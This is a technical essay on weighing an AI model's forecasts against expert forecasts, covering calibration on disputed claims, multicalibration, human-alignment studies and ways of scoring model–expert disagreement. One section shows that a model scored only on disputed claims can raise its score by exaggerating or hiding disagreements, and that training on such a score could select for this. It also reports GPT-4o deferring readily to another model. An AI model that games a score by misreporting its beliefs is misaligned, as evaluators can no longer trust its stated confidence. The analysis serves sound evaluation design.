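Even if the model is the better judge of this kind of claim, it doesn't follow that one should adopt its number and ignore the experts'. Joseph Raz argued for that step in his work on political authority, and Linda Zagzebski later applied his argument to belief. Raz's argument is that if an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, and I sometimes stick to my own view against it, I will make extra mistakes in those cases. I can do as well as the authority only by letting its judgment replace mine.

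Jennifer Lackey and other critics think an authority's opinion is evidence to weigh with the rest. She suggests deferring unless one is certain the authority is wrong. Defenders of deference reply that someone who could reliably spot the authority's mistakes about some claims would be the better judge of those claims, so the authority wouldn't be an authority on them.

That reply works against overruling the authority, but a reader can weigh the evidence without spotting the authority's mistakes. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and experts 70%, with independent errors. A reader who always follows the model with 80% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.160. If she still never overrules the model, but is 90% confident when the experts agree with it and 63% confident when they don't, her expected score improves to 0.143. The gain would be smaller if the model's probabilities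 already reflected the experts' opinion.

The reader may also be unsure whether she or the model is the better judge. One simple proposal is to weight each probability by her confidence that its source is the better judge. If she is 90% confident that the model is the better judge of the drug, she gets 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 25% = 74.5%. But an average always falls between the two opinions, and Christensen gives an example where the answer should be higher than both. Someone is 92% confident in a claim, having allowed for the chance of a mistake, and learns that an equally good judge independently reached 91%. The agreement makes a mistake less likely, so she should become more than 92% confident.

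It is hard to choose how much weight to give the model's forecast on a disputed claim. Confidence that the model is the better judge in general doesn't determine the weight. If the model's forecast is 80% and the reader's is 25%, she would have to give the model a weight of only about 27% to reach the 40% in the invented record, even if she were sure that the model had the better record overall.

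## Calibration where the model contradicts experts

A model can be calibrated on average and still be far too confident when it contradicts experts, as in the invented record in the first section. In a similar invented record with more disputes, the model gives 80% to each of 1,000 claims, and 800 come true. Experts think 900 of the claims are likely and the other 100 unlikely.

| Claims | Number | True | Frequency | Model's Brier score |
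|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree with the model | 900 | 765 | 85% | 0.13 |
| Experts disagree | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.43 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0.16 |

The model scored 0.43 on the disputed claims, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by assigning 50% to every claim. Yet its overall score of 0.16 is exactly what a calibrated forecaster who assigns 80% to every claim would be expected to get.

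The overall record looks fine because the two errors cancel out. The model is 5 percentage points too low on 900 claims and 45 points too high on 100. More generally, if experts dispute a share s of the claims and the model always says p, it is calibrated overall whenever

$$(1-s)(f_A - p) = s\,(p - f_D)$$

where f_A and f_D are the frequencies of truth among the agreed and disputed claims. If experts disputed only 1% of the claims, an excess of less than half a point on the agreed ones would hide the same 45-point error. Even if none of the 100 disputed claims had come true, the model would still have been calibrated at 80% as long as 800 of the 900 agreed claims had.

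The equation would allow a model to do better or worse than 80% on the disputed claims, but there is a general reason to expect it to do worse.

### Why disagreement selects for errors

Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no claims and experts are right on 95%. Out of 1,000 claims, the model gets 100 wrong and the experts get 50 wrong. How often the model is right when it disagrees with the experts depends on how many of those errors they share.

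| Out of 1,000 claims | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 880 |
| Only the experts right | 95 | 70 |
| Only the model right | 45 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 30 |
| Model right when they disagree | 32% | 22% |

When the model and the experts disagree about a yes-or-no claim, exactly one side is wrong. It is usually the model, which makes twice as many errors as the experts. If the model states 90% confidence whatever the experts think, it will be calibrated overall but right in only 32% of disputes, even if its errors are independent of theirs. Elga's rule requires a figure like this 32%, rather than the 90%.

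The more errors the model and the experts share, the less often the less accurate side is right when they disagree. For a given number of errors on each side, each additional shared error removes one dispute in which the model is right and one in which the experts are right, and the model is right in fewer to begin with. If it were wrong on all 50 claims that the experts get wrong, it would never be right in a dispute. Only data can show how many errors a model trained on experts' writing shares with them.

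The experts are also right less often in disputes (68% or 78%) than across all claims (95%), so a disagreement is a reason to be less confident in both sides. If the model were as accurate as the experts, it would be right in half of their disputes, however many errors they shared. To be right in 90% of disputes, it would need to be about 99.4% accurate overall if the errors were independent.

These percentages assume that all claims are equally difficult. Disputes probably occur mostly on hard claims, where the gap in accuracy between the model and the experts may be different. If the model were right on 70% of the hard claims and the experts on 75%, again with independent errors, the model would be right in 44% of their disputes on those claims.

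### When a confident dissenter is probably right

A model's average accuracy is also the wrong figure to use when it is unusually confident in a claim. Suppose it assigns a claim a 99% probability, while experts are 95% sure the claim is false. If the claim started at even odds and the model and the experts have independent evidence, the model's odds of 99 to 1 in favour and the experts' odds of 19 to 1 against combine to 99/19, or about 5.2 to 1 in favour. The claim is then about 84% likely to be true.

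The result is very sensitive to the model's confidence. It would be 50% if the model had said 95%, and 32% if it had said 90%. It also depends on the starting point. If O_m and O_e are the odds that the model and the experts give the claim, and O_0 are the odds before any evidence, the combined odds are

$$O = \frac{O_m \times O_e}{O_0}$$

We divide by the starting odds because both forecasts already include them. If only 10% of similar claims are true, the combined probability rises from 84% to 98%. This is because the experts' evidence has only moved them from 10% to 5%, so it is weak evidence against the claim, while the model's evidence has moved it from 10% to 99%.

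The answer also depends on the model's 99% being accurate. If claims the model rates at 99% come true only 97% of the time, the answer falls from 84% to 63%.

The experts' 95% also has to apply to this particular claim, not just to their judgments overall. Suppose the model is 99% confident on each of 1,000 claims and wrong on 10 of them. If the experts are wrong on 50 of the same claims, the model is right in at least 83% of the disagreements, whether or not the errors are independent. But claims that a model finds this easy may also be easy for experts. If the experts are wrong on only one of the 1,000, the model is right in at most one disagreement in 11. Near-certainty is therefore a reason to trust the model over experts only on claims where experts make a fair number of mistakes.

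### Calibration within groups

The obvious remedy is to require calibration on the disputed claims as well as overall. Write f(x) for the probability the model gives to claim x. It is perfectly calibrated on a set S of claims if, for every probability b that it states,

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid f(x) = b,\; x \in S) = b$$

This is conditional calibration. In the example at the start of this section, the left-hand side is 35% on the disputed claims when b is 80%.

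Multicalibration extends the requirement to many sets at once, including overlapping ones. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it to protect against discrimination, for example to stop a lender's forecasts from being right on average but wrong for one group of borrowers. In practice, the requirement has to be approximate. A forecaster is α-calibrated on S if, after leaving out at most a share α of S, the frequency of truth at every stated probability is within α of that probability. It is α-multicalibrated if this holds for every set in the chosen collection. The 2017 paper proves that a predictor only slightly more complex than the sets themselves can achieve this for any collection of large sets.

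The share of claims that the definition leaves out, α, could contain every dispute between the model and experts. Suppose experts doubt 1,000 claims, and the model doubts 950 of them but gives the other 50 a probability of 80%. With α = 0.05, the definition allows all 50 to be left out. An evaluator who cares about disputes therefore has to treat the disputed claims as a separate set, or choose an α well below their share of the 1,000.

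Making them their own set creates another difficulty, because whether a claim is disputed depends on the model's probability. If a correction lowers 80% to 35% on a claim that experts doubt, the model no longer contradicts them. One solution is to fix the set using the original probabilities. Another is to group claims by the experts' probability e and require calibration within each group:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid f(x) = b,\; e) = b \quad \text{for every } b \text{ and } e$$

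This covers disputes however they are defined, because any dispute is a particular combination of b and e. A model that meets this condition warrants full deference, at least on claims like those in the record, because the experts' number adds no information beyond the model's.

Calibration within groups takes more data than calibration on average. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures each group's error as the sum of its gaps at each stated probability, with each gap weighted by the share of all claims involved. The overall error is that of the worst group. Reducing it to ε takes a number of resolved claims proportional to 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/ε², because always stating the overall frequency is enough. For an error of 0.01, that is a million claims compared with ten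 thousand, ignoring constants that could change both numbers.

With a small, fixed number of groups, the requirement falls back to about 1/ε², because the learner can divide the claims by group membership and state the observed frequency in each division. One disagreement set creates only two divisions, so calibration on it is not much harder in principle than ordinary calibration. It is harder in practice because disputes are rare. A standard error of 5 percentage points requires about 100 disputed claims. Collecting them takes 1,000 resolved claims if experts dispute one in ten, and 10,000 if they dispute one in a hundred.

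A large disagreement set shows that at least one side is wrong, even before anyone knows which. Suppose the experts gave 25% to each of the 100 disputed claims that the model put at 80%. Whatever share of them came true, at least one side had to be off by 27.5 points or more. If 35% came true, the model was off by 45 points and the experts by 10. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove a general version of this in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. If two forecasters differ by more than ε on a share α of all claims, those claims can be split by whose forecast is higher. The larger part contains at least α/2 of all claims, and the two average forecasts there differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is more than ε/2 from the share that comes true.

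Roth and colleagues then use the disagreement to correct whichever forecaster was wrong. Lowering the model's 80% to 35% on the disputed claims improves its overall Brier score by 0.1 × 0.45², or about 0.02. They show that it takes few rounds of such corrections for the two forecasters to agree on almost everything. Both sides have to accept the same data, though, and agreement doesn't guarantee truth. Two forecasters could agree that rain is 50% likely every day even if a third could tell the wet days from the dry ones. For the few cases that remain in dispute, the paper suggests spending more time and human expertise than would be practical for every case.

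### When calibrated confidence misleads its user

Someone who uses a model's probability usually has an opinion of her own, and average calibration may not help her combine the two. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, consider a person who decides whether to act, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Before seeing the model's probability, the doctor has some confidence that the treatment will work. The researchers assume that higher confidence, whether hers or the model's, never makes her less willing to act. If she would treat a patient when she and the model are both 70% confident, she would also treat one when they are both 80% confident.

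Every such policy can be worse than the best possible one, even with a perfectly calibrated model. The table fills in numbers for the smallest example in the proof of this result. Each cell shows how often the treatment works, and the six filled cells contain equal numbers of patients.

| Doctor's confidence | Model says 37% | Model says 50% | Model says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | – | – |
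| Medium | 10% | 90% | – |
| High | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The model is calibrated, since the columns average 37%, 50% and 90%. The doctor's confidence is informative too, because the treatment works for 10%, 50% and 63% of the patients in the three rows. If she should treat whenever success is more likely than not, the best policy treats only the three groups with a 90% success rate, and it is right for 90% of patients. But when the model's probability is 50%, that policy has her treat if her own confidence is medium and not if it is high, which no sensible policy would do. The best sensible policy also treats the group with high confidence and a model probability of 50%, and it is right for 77% of patients.

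The example is contrived, but the problem has the same cause as in the 1,000 claims. The model is calibrated on average across the doctor's confidence levels but badly miscalibrated at some of them.

The proposed remedy is alignment. A model's confidence is perfectly aligned with a person's if the frequency of truth never falls when both confidences rise or stay the same. Some sensible policy is then provably optimal. The costs used earlier for a decision threshold t were a loss of t for acting wrongly and 1 − t for wrongly holding back. With these costs, if violations of alignment are no larger than α, apart from a small share of cases that the definition leaves out, some sensible policy falls short of the best policy by at most α(1 + t/2). At a threshold of 50% and α = 0.1, that is 0.125. This is not a strong guarantee, since even a policy that was always wrong would lose only 0.5.

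Multicalibration is enough for alignment. Suppose that, within each level of the person's confidence, the frequency of truth is always within α/2 of the model's probability. If the model's probability is b in one group of cases and at least b in another, the frequency is at most b + α/2 in the first group and at least b − α/2 in the second. The first frequency can therefore exceed the second by no more than α, whatever the person's confidence was in either group.

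One way to achieve this is to divide past cases by the person's confidence and recalibrate the model separately on each group, using bins of equal size. In the table, the model would then give 10% or 90% where each is correct, and a doctor who followed it would be right for 90% of patients. According to Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, the number of past cases needed grows with the number of confidence levels and with 1/α². It also doubles if the rarest confidence level becomes half as common.

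### Tests with people

This theory was partly a response to disappointing results from user studies. In work that Nalisnick and colleagues review, one team found that people tended to decide better when the AI's stated confidence was skewed away from its calibrated value. Another found that showing confidence scores helped, but calibrating them made no difference.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested whether alignment explains such results by analysing 15,063 predictions that 471 Americans had made in an earlier study. Participants named the period of a painting, detected sarcasm in Reddit posts, recognised a city from a photograph or guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their confidence before and after seeing the AI's.

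The researchers scored each set of confidences by its AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher confidence than a random negative one. Seeing the AI's confidence improved people's AUC on all four tasks. But people with the AI beat the AI alone only on the city task, where its confidence was also best aligned with theirs. On paintings, the AI alone scored 86.7%, people alone 72.7% and people with the AI 82.0%. On the census task, the figures were 80.0%, 77.3% and 79.9%.

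Calibration error was similar for the painting task (0.084) and the census task (0.109), but alignment was much worse for the census task. Its largest violation was 0.30, compared with 0.06 for paintings. This means one group of census cases came true 30 percentage points more often than another group in which both the person and the AI were at least as confident. But four tasks are very few, and they differ in much more than alignment. Even on paintings, where the violations were fairly small, people had no advantage over the AI alone. The researchers advise caution because they didn't vary alignment within a task.

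In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) report an experiment in which 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Each participant saw 21 of the cards, stated a confidence that the drawn card was red and made a first guess. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their minds. In the three main groups of about 100 people, the AI's probabilities were calibrated by design, since the piles to which it gave a particular chance of red contained that share of red cards on average.

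The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group, people tended to see fewer red cards when the pile had more of them than the AI's probability suggested. So for a given AI probability, the people who were more confident of red were often looking at piles with fewer red cards. The largest violation was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.06 in a group that saw an unbiased selection and 0.10 in a group with the opposite bias. The measured calibration error did not reveal the problem, as it was lowest in the poorly aligned group, at 0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 in the other two.

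Among people whose first guess was not the best one, the share who switched to the best colour was at least 15 percentage points higher in the two better-aligned groups. But these groups also saw different cards, so the quality of their own information differed too, though the researchers tried to allow for this by separating the results by first guess. A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison because its members saw the same kinds of cards as the poorly aligned group, but with AI probabilities corrected by multicalibration, using data from 302 other people. The correction lowered the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12. The share of best final guesses rose by only about 2 points, and the evidence for an improvement was strong only among people whose first guess was already the best one.

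The theorem also doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the larger effect. It concerns the best result a sensible policy could achieve. The researchers calculated that this barely differed between the groups, but people's actual results differed much more.

Ease of learning may account for part of the difference. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies someone who makes decisions repeatedly and learns the outcome each time. Without alignment, she may have to learn separately what to do for every combination of her confidence and the AI's, which means 48 combinations if she has four levels and the AI has twelve. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only four thresholds on the AI's probability, one for each level of her own confidence. The paper proves that her total losses while learning can then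 stop depending on how many levels the AI uses. This matters for disputes with experts because most readers see too few such disputes to learn each combination separately.

### Bad reasoning and missing information

A model may be overconfident in disputes because it reasons badly or because the experts have information it lacks, and its record looks the same in both cases. Suppose the 100 disputed claims in the opening example all rest on very small trials. If the model's input included the trial sizes but it gave them too little weight, it reasoned badly, and better training could lower its probability on those claims to about 35% without any new information.

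Suppose instead that all 1,000 claims look identical to the model, and the experts doubt 100 of them because they have heard that patients were dropping out of the trials. Then 80% is the best probability the model could give, however much it trained on the same inputs. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that their negative result holds here too. Even if a model states the exact frequency of truth given everything it sees, every sensible way of combining its probability with the person's can still fall short of the best policy.

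To find out whether the model lacked information the experts had or failed to use something in its input, an evaluator can give it the experts' information and see whether its disputed forecasts improve. This works only if someone can write down what the experts know, which may be difficult for a doctor's impression of a patient. Another test is to give an independent analyst only the model's input. If the analyst's forecasts on the disputed claims are much better, the model failed to use something in that input. If they are no better, missing information is more likely, although the analyst may have made the same mistake.

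Someone who knows the experts' opinion can correct the model's 80% to 35% on disputed claims without knowing why the model is wrong. But the cause affects how long the correction will stay valid. If the experts publish the drop-out figures and a later model reads them, its remaining disagreements with the experts will no longer come from lacking those figures, and a reader who keeps lowering its forecasts to 35% may be making good forecasts worse. If the cause was bad reasoning, publishing the figures won't help, but a new version of the model might.

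A reader who doesn't know the experts' opinion can't rely on the model's confidence to reveal a dispute. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested this in content moderation, using comments on which human raters were sometimes divided. The model's confidence had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how divided the raters were, and it was often highest on sarcastic or coded comments that split them. Breaking the judgment into smaller questions and measuring how much the answers varied raised the correlation to 0.60. However, the study measured disagreement among raters, not between a model and experts.

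### Telling the model what the experts think

If the model sees the experts' probability before giving its own, it can in principle be calibrated at every level of expert opinion. Otherwise, it can achieve this only if its probability already reflects everything the experts' opinion would add. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore let the model's confidence depend on the person's, though most AI assistants don't do this.

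An ideal reasoner that had seen the experts' probability would be sure that it was calibrated in disputes with them. If its probability is m after taking everything into account, including the experts' probability e, then it expects claims with that combination of m and e to come true with frequency m. The statistician Philip Dawid proved a similar result for a Bayesian forecaster who makes a long series of forecasts. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) explains that such a forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run on any subset of days chosen by a computable rule from past outcomes and the current forecast. But this certainty follows from the forecaster's own assumptions, which may be wrong, and no forecasting system is calibrated in this way for every possible sequence of outcomes. A model's assurance that it has already allowed for expert opinion is therefore not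 evidence that it has done so correctly.

It is better to give the model the experts' probability than just their verdict, because an expert who says yes could be 55% or 95% sure. Nalisnick and colleagues simulated the best possible combination of a model's probability with a single yes or no from a human. The combined probability was calibrated within the groups of cases that the model could distinguish, but not within those that the human could. Within the human's groups, the calibration error was 0.09 when the model and the human had overlapping information and 0.14 when their information was independent.

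Seeing the experts' opinion should also make the model disagree less often. Under the assumptions of the earlier odds calculation, a model that was 90% confident on its own should drop to 32% when it learns that experts are 95% sure of the opposite, and so change sides. It should keep disagreeing only if its original confidence was above 95%. The model would be right in most of the remaining disputes.

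A reader needs to know whether the model had seen the experts' opinion before it gave its probability. Suppose the model is 99% sure of a claim, learns that experts are 95% sure the claim is false, and correctly moves to 84%. A reader who combines that 84% with the experts' forecast again will get about 22%, because this counts the experts twice. The safest practice is to record the model's probability both before and after it sees the experts' forecast. The first can be combined with that forecast, and the second is meant to be used alone.

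There is little evidence about how well language models make this adjustment. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had pairs of models discuss questions on which they disagreed. The error in their confidence was about 0.10 when they kept or switched to a right answer, and about 0.50 when they kept or switched to a wrong one. That gap exaggerates the problem because, as Dorst pointed out, even a rational forecaster is overconfident on its own wrong answers. More worryingly, GPT-4o changed its answer so readily that its discussions with a Claude model mostly ended with Claude's answer, right or wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, and it was responding to another model rather than a panel of experts. But if a model defers this easily, its second probability will mostly repeat the experts' opinion, and a record of those probabilities will contain few disputes to learn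 from.

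## How to score the disagreement set

The way an evaluator selects disputed claims can determine whether the model or the experts score better on them. Disputes between the two are rare, so the evaluator will want to learn as much as possible from each one, and the natural method is to compare the two sides' scores on those claims alone.

### Picking claims by how they turned out

Collecting only cases where the experts turned out to be wrong, and checking whether an AI model had disagreed with them, is a bad way to test the model. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if people check forecasts only after disasters, someone who predicts disaster every time will look better than an honest forecaster. Newspapers judged forecasts this way after the financial crisis of 2008, when they celebrated the few economists who had predicted it.

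The researchers simulated 10,000 draws of a quantity with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster had partial information about each draw and used it as well as possible. A second had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all the draws, the second forecaster's mean squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the first. But on draws above 1.64, roughly the largest 5%, the second forecaster's error was smaller, at 1.61 compared with 2.12.

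The effect is even stronger with yes-or-no claims. Suppose experts give a 20% probability to each of 100 claims, and 20 of them come true. Someone who collects the experts' failures will collect those 20 claims. A model that also assigned 20% to every claim was perfectly calibrated on the full 100, but its Brier score on this collection is 0.64, while a model that assigned 100% to every claim scores 0, the best possible score.

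The proof is short. Suppose the evaluator gives true claims a weight of w₁ and false ones a weight of w₀. If a forecaster believes that a claim has probability b and reports p, its expected weighted score is

$$w_1\, b\, S(p,1) + w_0\,(1-b)\, S(p,0)$$

Dividing by w₁b + w₀(1 − b), which doesn't depend on p, turns this into the ordinary expected score of someone whose belief is

$$b^* = \frac{w_1 b}{w_1 b + w_0 (1-b)}$$

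Since S is proper, the best report is b\* rather than b. For example, if an evaluator scores every case where the experts failed but only one in ten where they succeeded, a model that believes the experts have a 20% chance of failing gets its best expected score by reporting 71%.

*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) discusses two proper ways to modify the log score to emphasise particular outcomes. The conditional score evaluates only the shape of the forecast within the range of interest, such as rainfall above 50 millimetres. As Allen (2023) points out in *Weighted scoringRules*, it leaves out how likely the forecast made that range. The censored score adds a score for that probability. Neither is useful for yes-or-no claims. If the outcome of interest is "the claim is true", the conditional score is zero for every forecast, and the censored score is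 the same as the ordinary log score.

An evaluator can also select by outcome unintentionally. Suppose a model and a panel forecast 100 claims of the form "this drug will win approval by the end of 2030". By the end of 2027, 20 of the drugs have won approval, but most of the other claims are still unresolved. An evaluator who scores claims as they resolve will therefore score mostly true ones, and an overly optimistic model will look more accurate than it is until the rest resolve. It is safer to wait until the deadline and score all the claims that share it together.

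### Picking claims by what the model says

An evaluator can safely choose claims using anything fixed before the model gives its probability, such as the topic, the date or the experts' probability. The model's report then can't affect whether a claim counts, so honest reporting still gives the model the best expected score. For example, the evaluator can score only the claims that experts rate below 10%, or only those on which an older model contradicted the experts, although a new model may agree with the experts on many of those.

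The disagreement set is different because it depends on the model's own report. Write e for the experts' probability, q for what the model believes and p for what it reports. By the identity that showed the Brier score to be proper, the model expects the experts to score q(1 − q) + (e − q)² and itself to score q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Its expected gain over the experts is therefore

$$(e-q)^2 - (p-q)^2$$

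Suppose the experts' estimate is 30%, the model's own estimate is 36%, and only gaps above 10 percentage points count. If the model reports 36%, the claim stays out of the set and the model gains nothing. If it reports 41%, the claim counts, and the expected gain is 0.06² − 0.05² = 0.0011. Reporting just above 40% would raise the expected gain to almost 0.002. In general, the model gains by exaggerating whenever its own estimate differs from the experts' by more than half the margin but not by more than the full margin.

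That calculation assumes the evaluator adds up the gains. If the evaluator averages them over the disagreement set instead, the model may score higher by hiding disagreements. Suppose its average gain so far is 0.04, and its actual estimate for a new claim is 15 points higher than the experts'. Reporting that estimate honestly has an expected gain of 0.0225, which would lower the average. The model can keep the claim out of the set by reporting a gap of only 10 points.

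Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove a similar result for people who choose which questions to answer on forecasting websites. Suppose the crowd gives an event 5% and a forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen. She can beat the crowd by at most 0.05² = 0.0025, so if her average lead over the crowd is already larger than that, answering will reduce it. The problem disappears if the website adds up the differences instead of averaging them.

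If developers train a language model on the score, or keep whichever version scores best, they will tend to end up with versions that exaggerate or hide disagreements in ways that raise the score. This can happen without the model planning it.

Checking calibration within the disagreement set is still fine. Lerch and colleagues note that grouping claims by the forecast, unlike grouping them by the outcome, doesn't undermine calibration checks, because an ideal forecaster passes in every such group. The same is true of groups defined by both the forecast and the experts' probability, if the forecaster has taken the experts' probability into account. Problems arise when the score on the set becomes a target to maximise.

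### Scoring the difference on every claim

The remedy is to score the difference between the model and the experts on every claim, including those where they agree. For one claim with outcome y, the Brier gain is

$$G = (e-y)^2 - (p-y)^2 = (p-e)(2y-p-e)$$

A positive gain means the model did better than the experts. If the model repeats the experts' number, p − e is zero and so is the gain. Small disagreements have little influence, so the evaluator doesn't need a margin to separate disputes from agreements. The rule is also proper, because the model can't change the experts' term. The model's expected gain is highest when it reports q, and is then (e − q)², which is never negative. If the evaluator gives skipped claims a gain of zero and divides by the total number of claims, the model has no reason to skip any.

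The previous section began with a model that gave 80% to 1,000 claims. Suppose the experts also gave 80% to 900 of them but gave 25% to the other 100, and 35 of those 100 disputed claims came true.

| Claims | Number | Experts' Brier score | Model's Brier score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree | 900 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Experts disagree | 100 | 0.238 | 0.430 | −0.193 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.141 | 0.160 | −0.019 |

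The model was perfectly calibrated overall, but it would have done better by copying the experts. The evaluator can break the total down by the size of the gap, as this table does. This doesn't bring back the incentive to exaggerate, because moving a claim to another row changes the total only through the model's score on that claim.

The model's score has to be compared with the score of the consensus, not with the average score of the individual experts. Suppose one expert says 20%, another says 60%, and the model copies their mean of 40%. If the claim is true, the experts' Brier scores average 0.40 and the model scores 0.36. If it is false, the figures are 0.20 and 0.16. The model scores 0.04 better either way, though it adds no information. Sempere and Lawsen prove that under a rule that compares forecasters with the average score, copying the mean never scores worse than that average,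 and scores better whenever forecasters differ.

The experts' number also has to be protected from manipulation by anyone who wants the model to look good. Sempere and Lawsen recall that after a suspect 2017 poll put the singer Kid Rock ahead in a US Senate race, the price of a contract on his opponent fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 on the betting site PredictIt. An evaluator who used the price at that moment as the consensus would have given the model an easy number to beat. An average over several days chosen in advance would be harder to manipulate.

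### The log version as a bet

With the log score, the gain on a claim is

$$\ln\frac{p}{e} \;\text{ if it is true}, \qquad \ln\frac{1-p}{1-e} \;\text{ if it is false}$$

A model that assigns a claim 80% probability when the experts assign it 25% gains 1.16 if the claim is true and loses 1.32 if it is false. If the model's probability is correct, its expected gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖e), as *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) notes. In this example, the divergence is 0.67.

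Economists use the same formula to run prediction markets. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market with one current probability, which anyone can replace with their own. When the outcome is known, each participant receives the score of the probability they stated minus the score of the one they replaced. A participant who repeats the current probability therefore gets nothing, and one who makes it worse has to pay. The intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first probability to the last. Scoring a model against experts amounts to treating their forecast as the current probability and letting the model replace it.

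Hanson shows that changing the probability is equivalent to making a series of tiny bets, each at the current odds. The log gain also corresponds to a single bet. Suppose the model has $1 and divides it between "true" and "false" in proportion to its own probabilities, at odds set by the experts. In the drug example, it bets 80 cents on success and 20 cents on failure. Each cent bet pays back 4 cents if the drug succeeds, or 1.33 cents if it fails, so the model ends up with $3.20 or 27 cents. The logarithms of those amounts in dollars are its gains of 1.16 and −1.32. If the model bets all its money this way on each claim in turn, the logarithm of its final wealth is its total log gain.

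On the 100 disputed claims in the table, the model would have lost nearly all its money. The experts' estimate of 25% was also a little off, since 35% of the claims came true. A model that assigned 35% to every claim would have finished with about $12.

### The difference ranks models as the Brier score does

Subtracting the experts' score doesn't change how models rank if they all judge the same claims, because the evaluator subtracts the same number from each. It therefore gives models no extra reward for knowing things the experts don't. If the experts score 0.13, one model 0.12 and another 0.15, the gains are 0.01 and −0.02, and the models stay in the same order. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a developer of forecasting systems, proves that the order stays the same and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench,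 a benchmark of questions about future events. A model that copies the experts almost perfectly can therefore rank first if the other models deviate from them and do worse.

When models answer different claims, the two rankings can differ only because some models faced claims that the experts found harder. The usual correction estimates each claim's difficulty from everyone's scores. According to Vaticinus Research, this correction also removes the experts' score, so the rankings agree again.

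The difference is still useful because zero means the model did as well as copying the expert forecast, whereas a Brier score of 0.12 doesn't show whether the model did better or worse than copying. The baseline depends on which expert forecast the evaluator uses. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) points out that ForecastBench scores models against a market price ten days newer than the one in their prompts. A model that copied the price in its prompt would have scored about 0.008 worse than the newer price on average, so its gain would have been negative.

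### Measuring incremental information

A model can also score worse than the experts on every proper score and still contain information they lack. Suppose the experts give 50% to each of 100 claims. The model gives 90% to half of them and 10% to the other half, and 60% of the first half and 40% of the second turn out to be true. Its Brier score is 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the experts, because it is far too confident. But someone who reads its 90% as 60% and its 10% as 40% would score 0.24 and beat the experts.

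Economists look for this kind of information with an encompassing regression. It predicts the outcome from both forecasts, usually after converting them to log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(Y=1) = \beta_0 + \beta_e\,\text{logit}(e) + \beta_m\,\text{logit}(m)$$

Here m is the model's stated probability. If β_m is zero, the experts' forecast "encompasses" the model's, meaning the model adds nothing to it. If β_m is 1 and the other two coefficients are zero, a reader can adopt the model's probability and ignore the experts'. If β_e and β_m are both 1, the experts and the model have independent evidence. The formula then becomes the previous section's rule for multiplying odds, with β₀ equal to minus the log of the starting odds.

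*At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) uses a very similar regression to compare new recession forecasts with existing ones. In one comparison, the coefficient was 0.63 for the new forecast and 0.003 for the old one (p = 0.96), which fits the paper's conclusion that the old forecasts added nothing. In another, the coefficient was 0.75 for the new forecast and 0.31 for the old one (p = 0.24), which could mean that the old forecast was uninformative or that there were too few recessions to tell.

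The coefficients are also unreliable when the model stays close to the experts. If m and e are nearly equal on every claim, the regression can't tell which of them deserves the credit, and small changes in the data can shift the weight from one to the other. The gain in log-likelihood avoids this problem by comparing how well the outcomes can be predicted with and without the model:

$$\Delta LL = \frac{1}{N}\Big[LL(y \mid e, m) - LL(y \mid e)\Big]$$

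LL is the sum of the log probabilities that the fitted regression gives to the actual outcomes, so ΔLL is the average improvement in log score from adding the model's forecast. In the example with the overconfident model, β_m is 0.18 and ΔLL is 0.020.

Even a useless forecast will usually seem to help, because the regression can use it to fit noise. If the model adds nothing, 2N × ΔLL averages 1 in large samples, so ΔLL averages 1/(2N). That is 0.005 for 100 claims, a quarter of the gain in the example. Vaticinus Research subtracts this amount, and doing so removed about three-quarters of the language models' apparent gain on ForecastBench. Another approach, cross-fitting, fits the regression on half the claims, measures the gain on the other half, and then swaps the halves. A useless forecast then tends to get a negative gain.

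The remaining noise is large. Vaticinus Research split the claims in each ForecastBench round into random halves and compared the models' rankings on the two halves. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.22 for β_m and 0.09 for ΔLL. The preprint therefore uses ΔLL to measure what groups of models add, rather than to rank individual models.

This kind of regression can also miss a pattern that occurs only in disputes. In the invented record used earlier, two AI systems each said either 80% or 40%, and every claim they disagreed on was false. A regression fitted to that record gives the disputed claims about a 63% probability of being true. Adding a term for whether the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of 50% would correct this, but estimating it requires more disputed claims.

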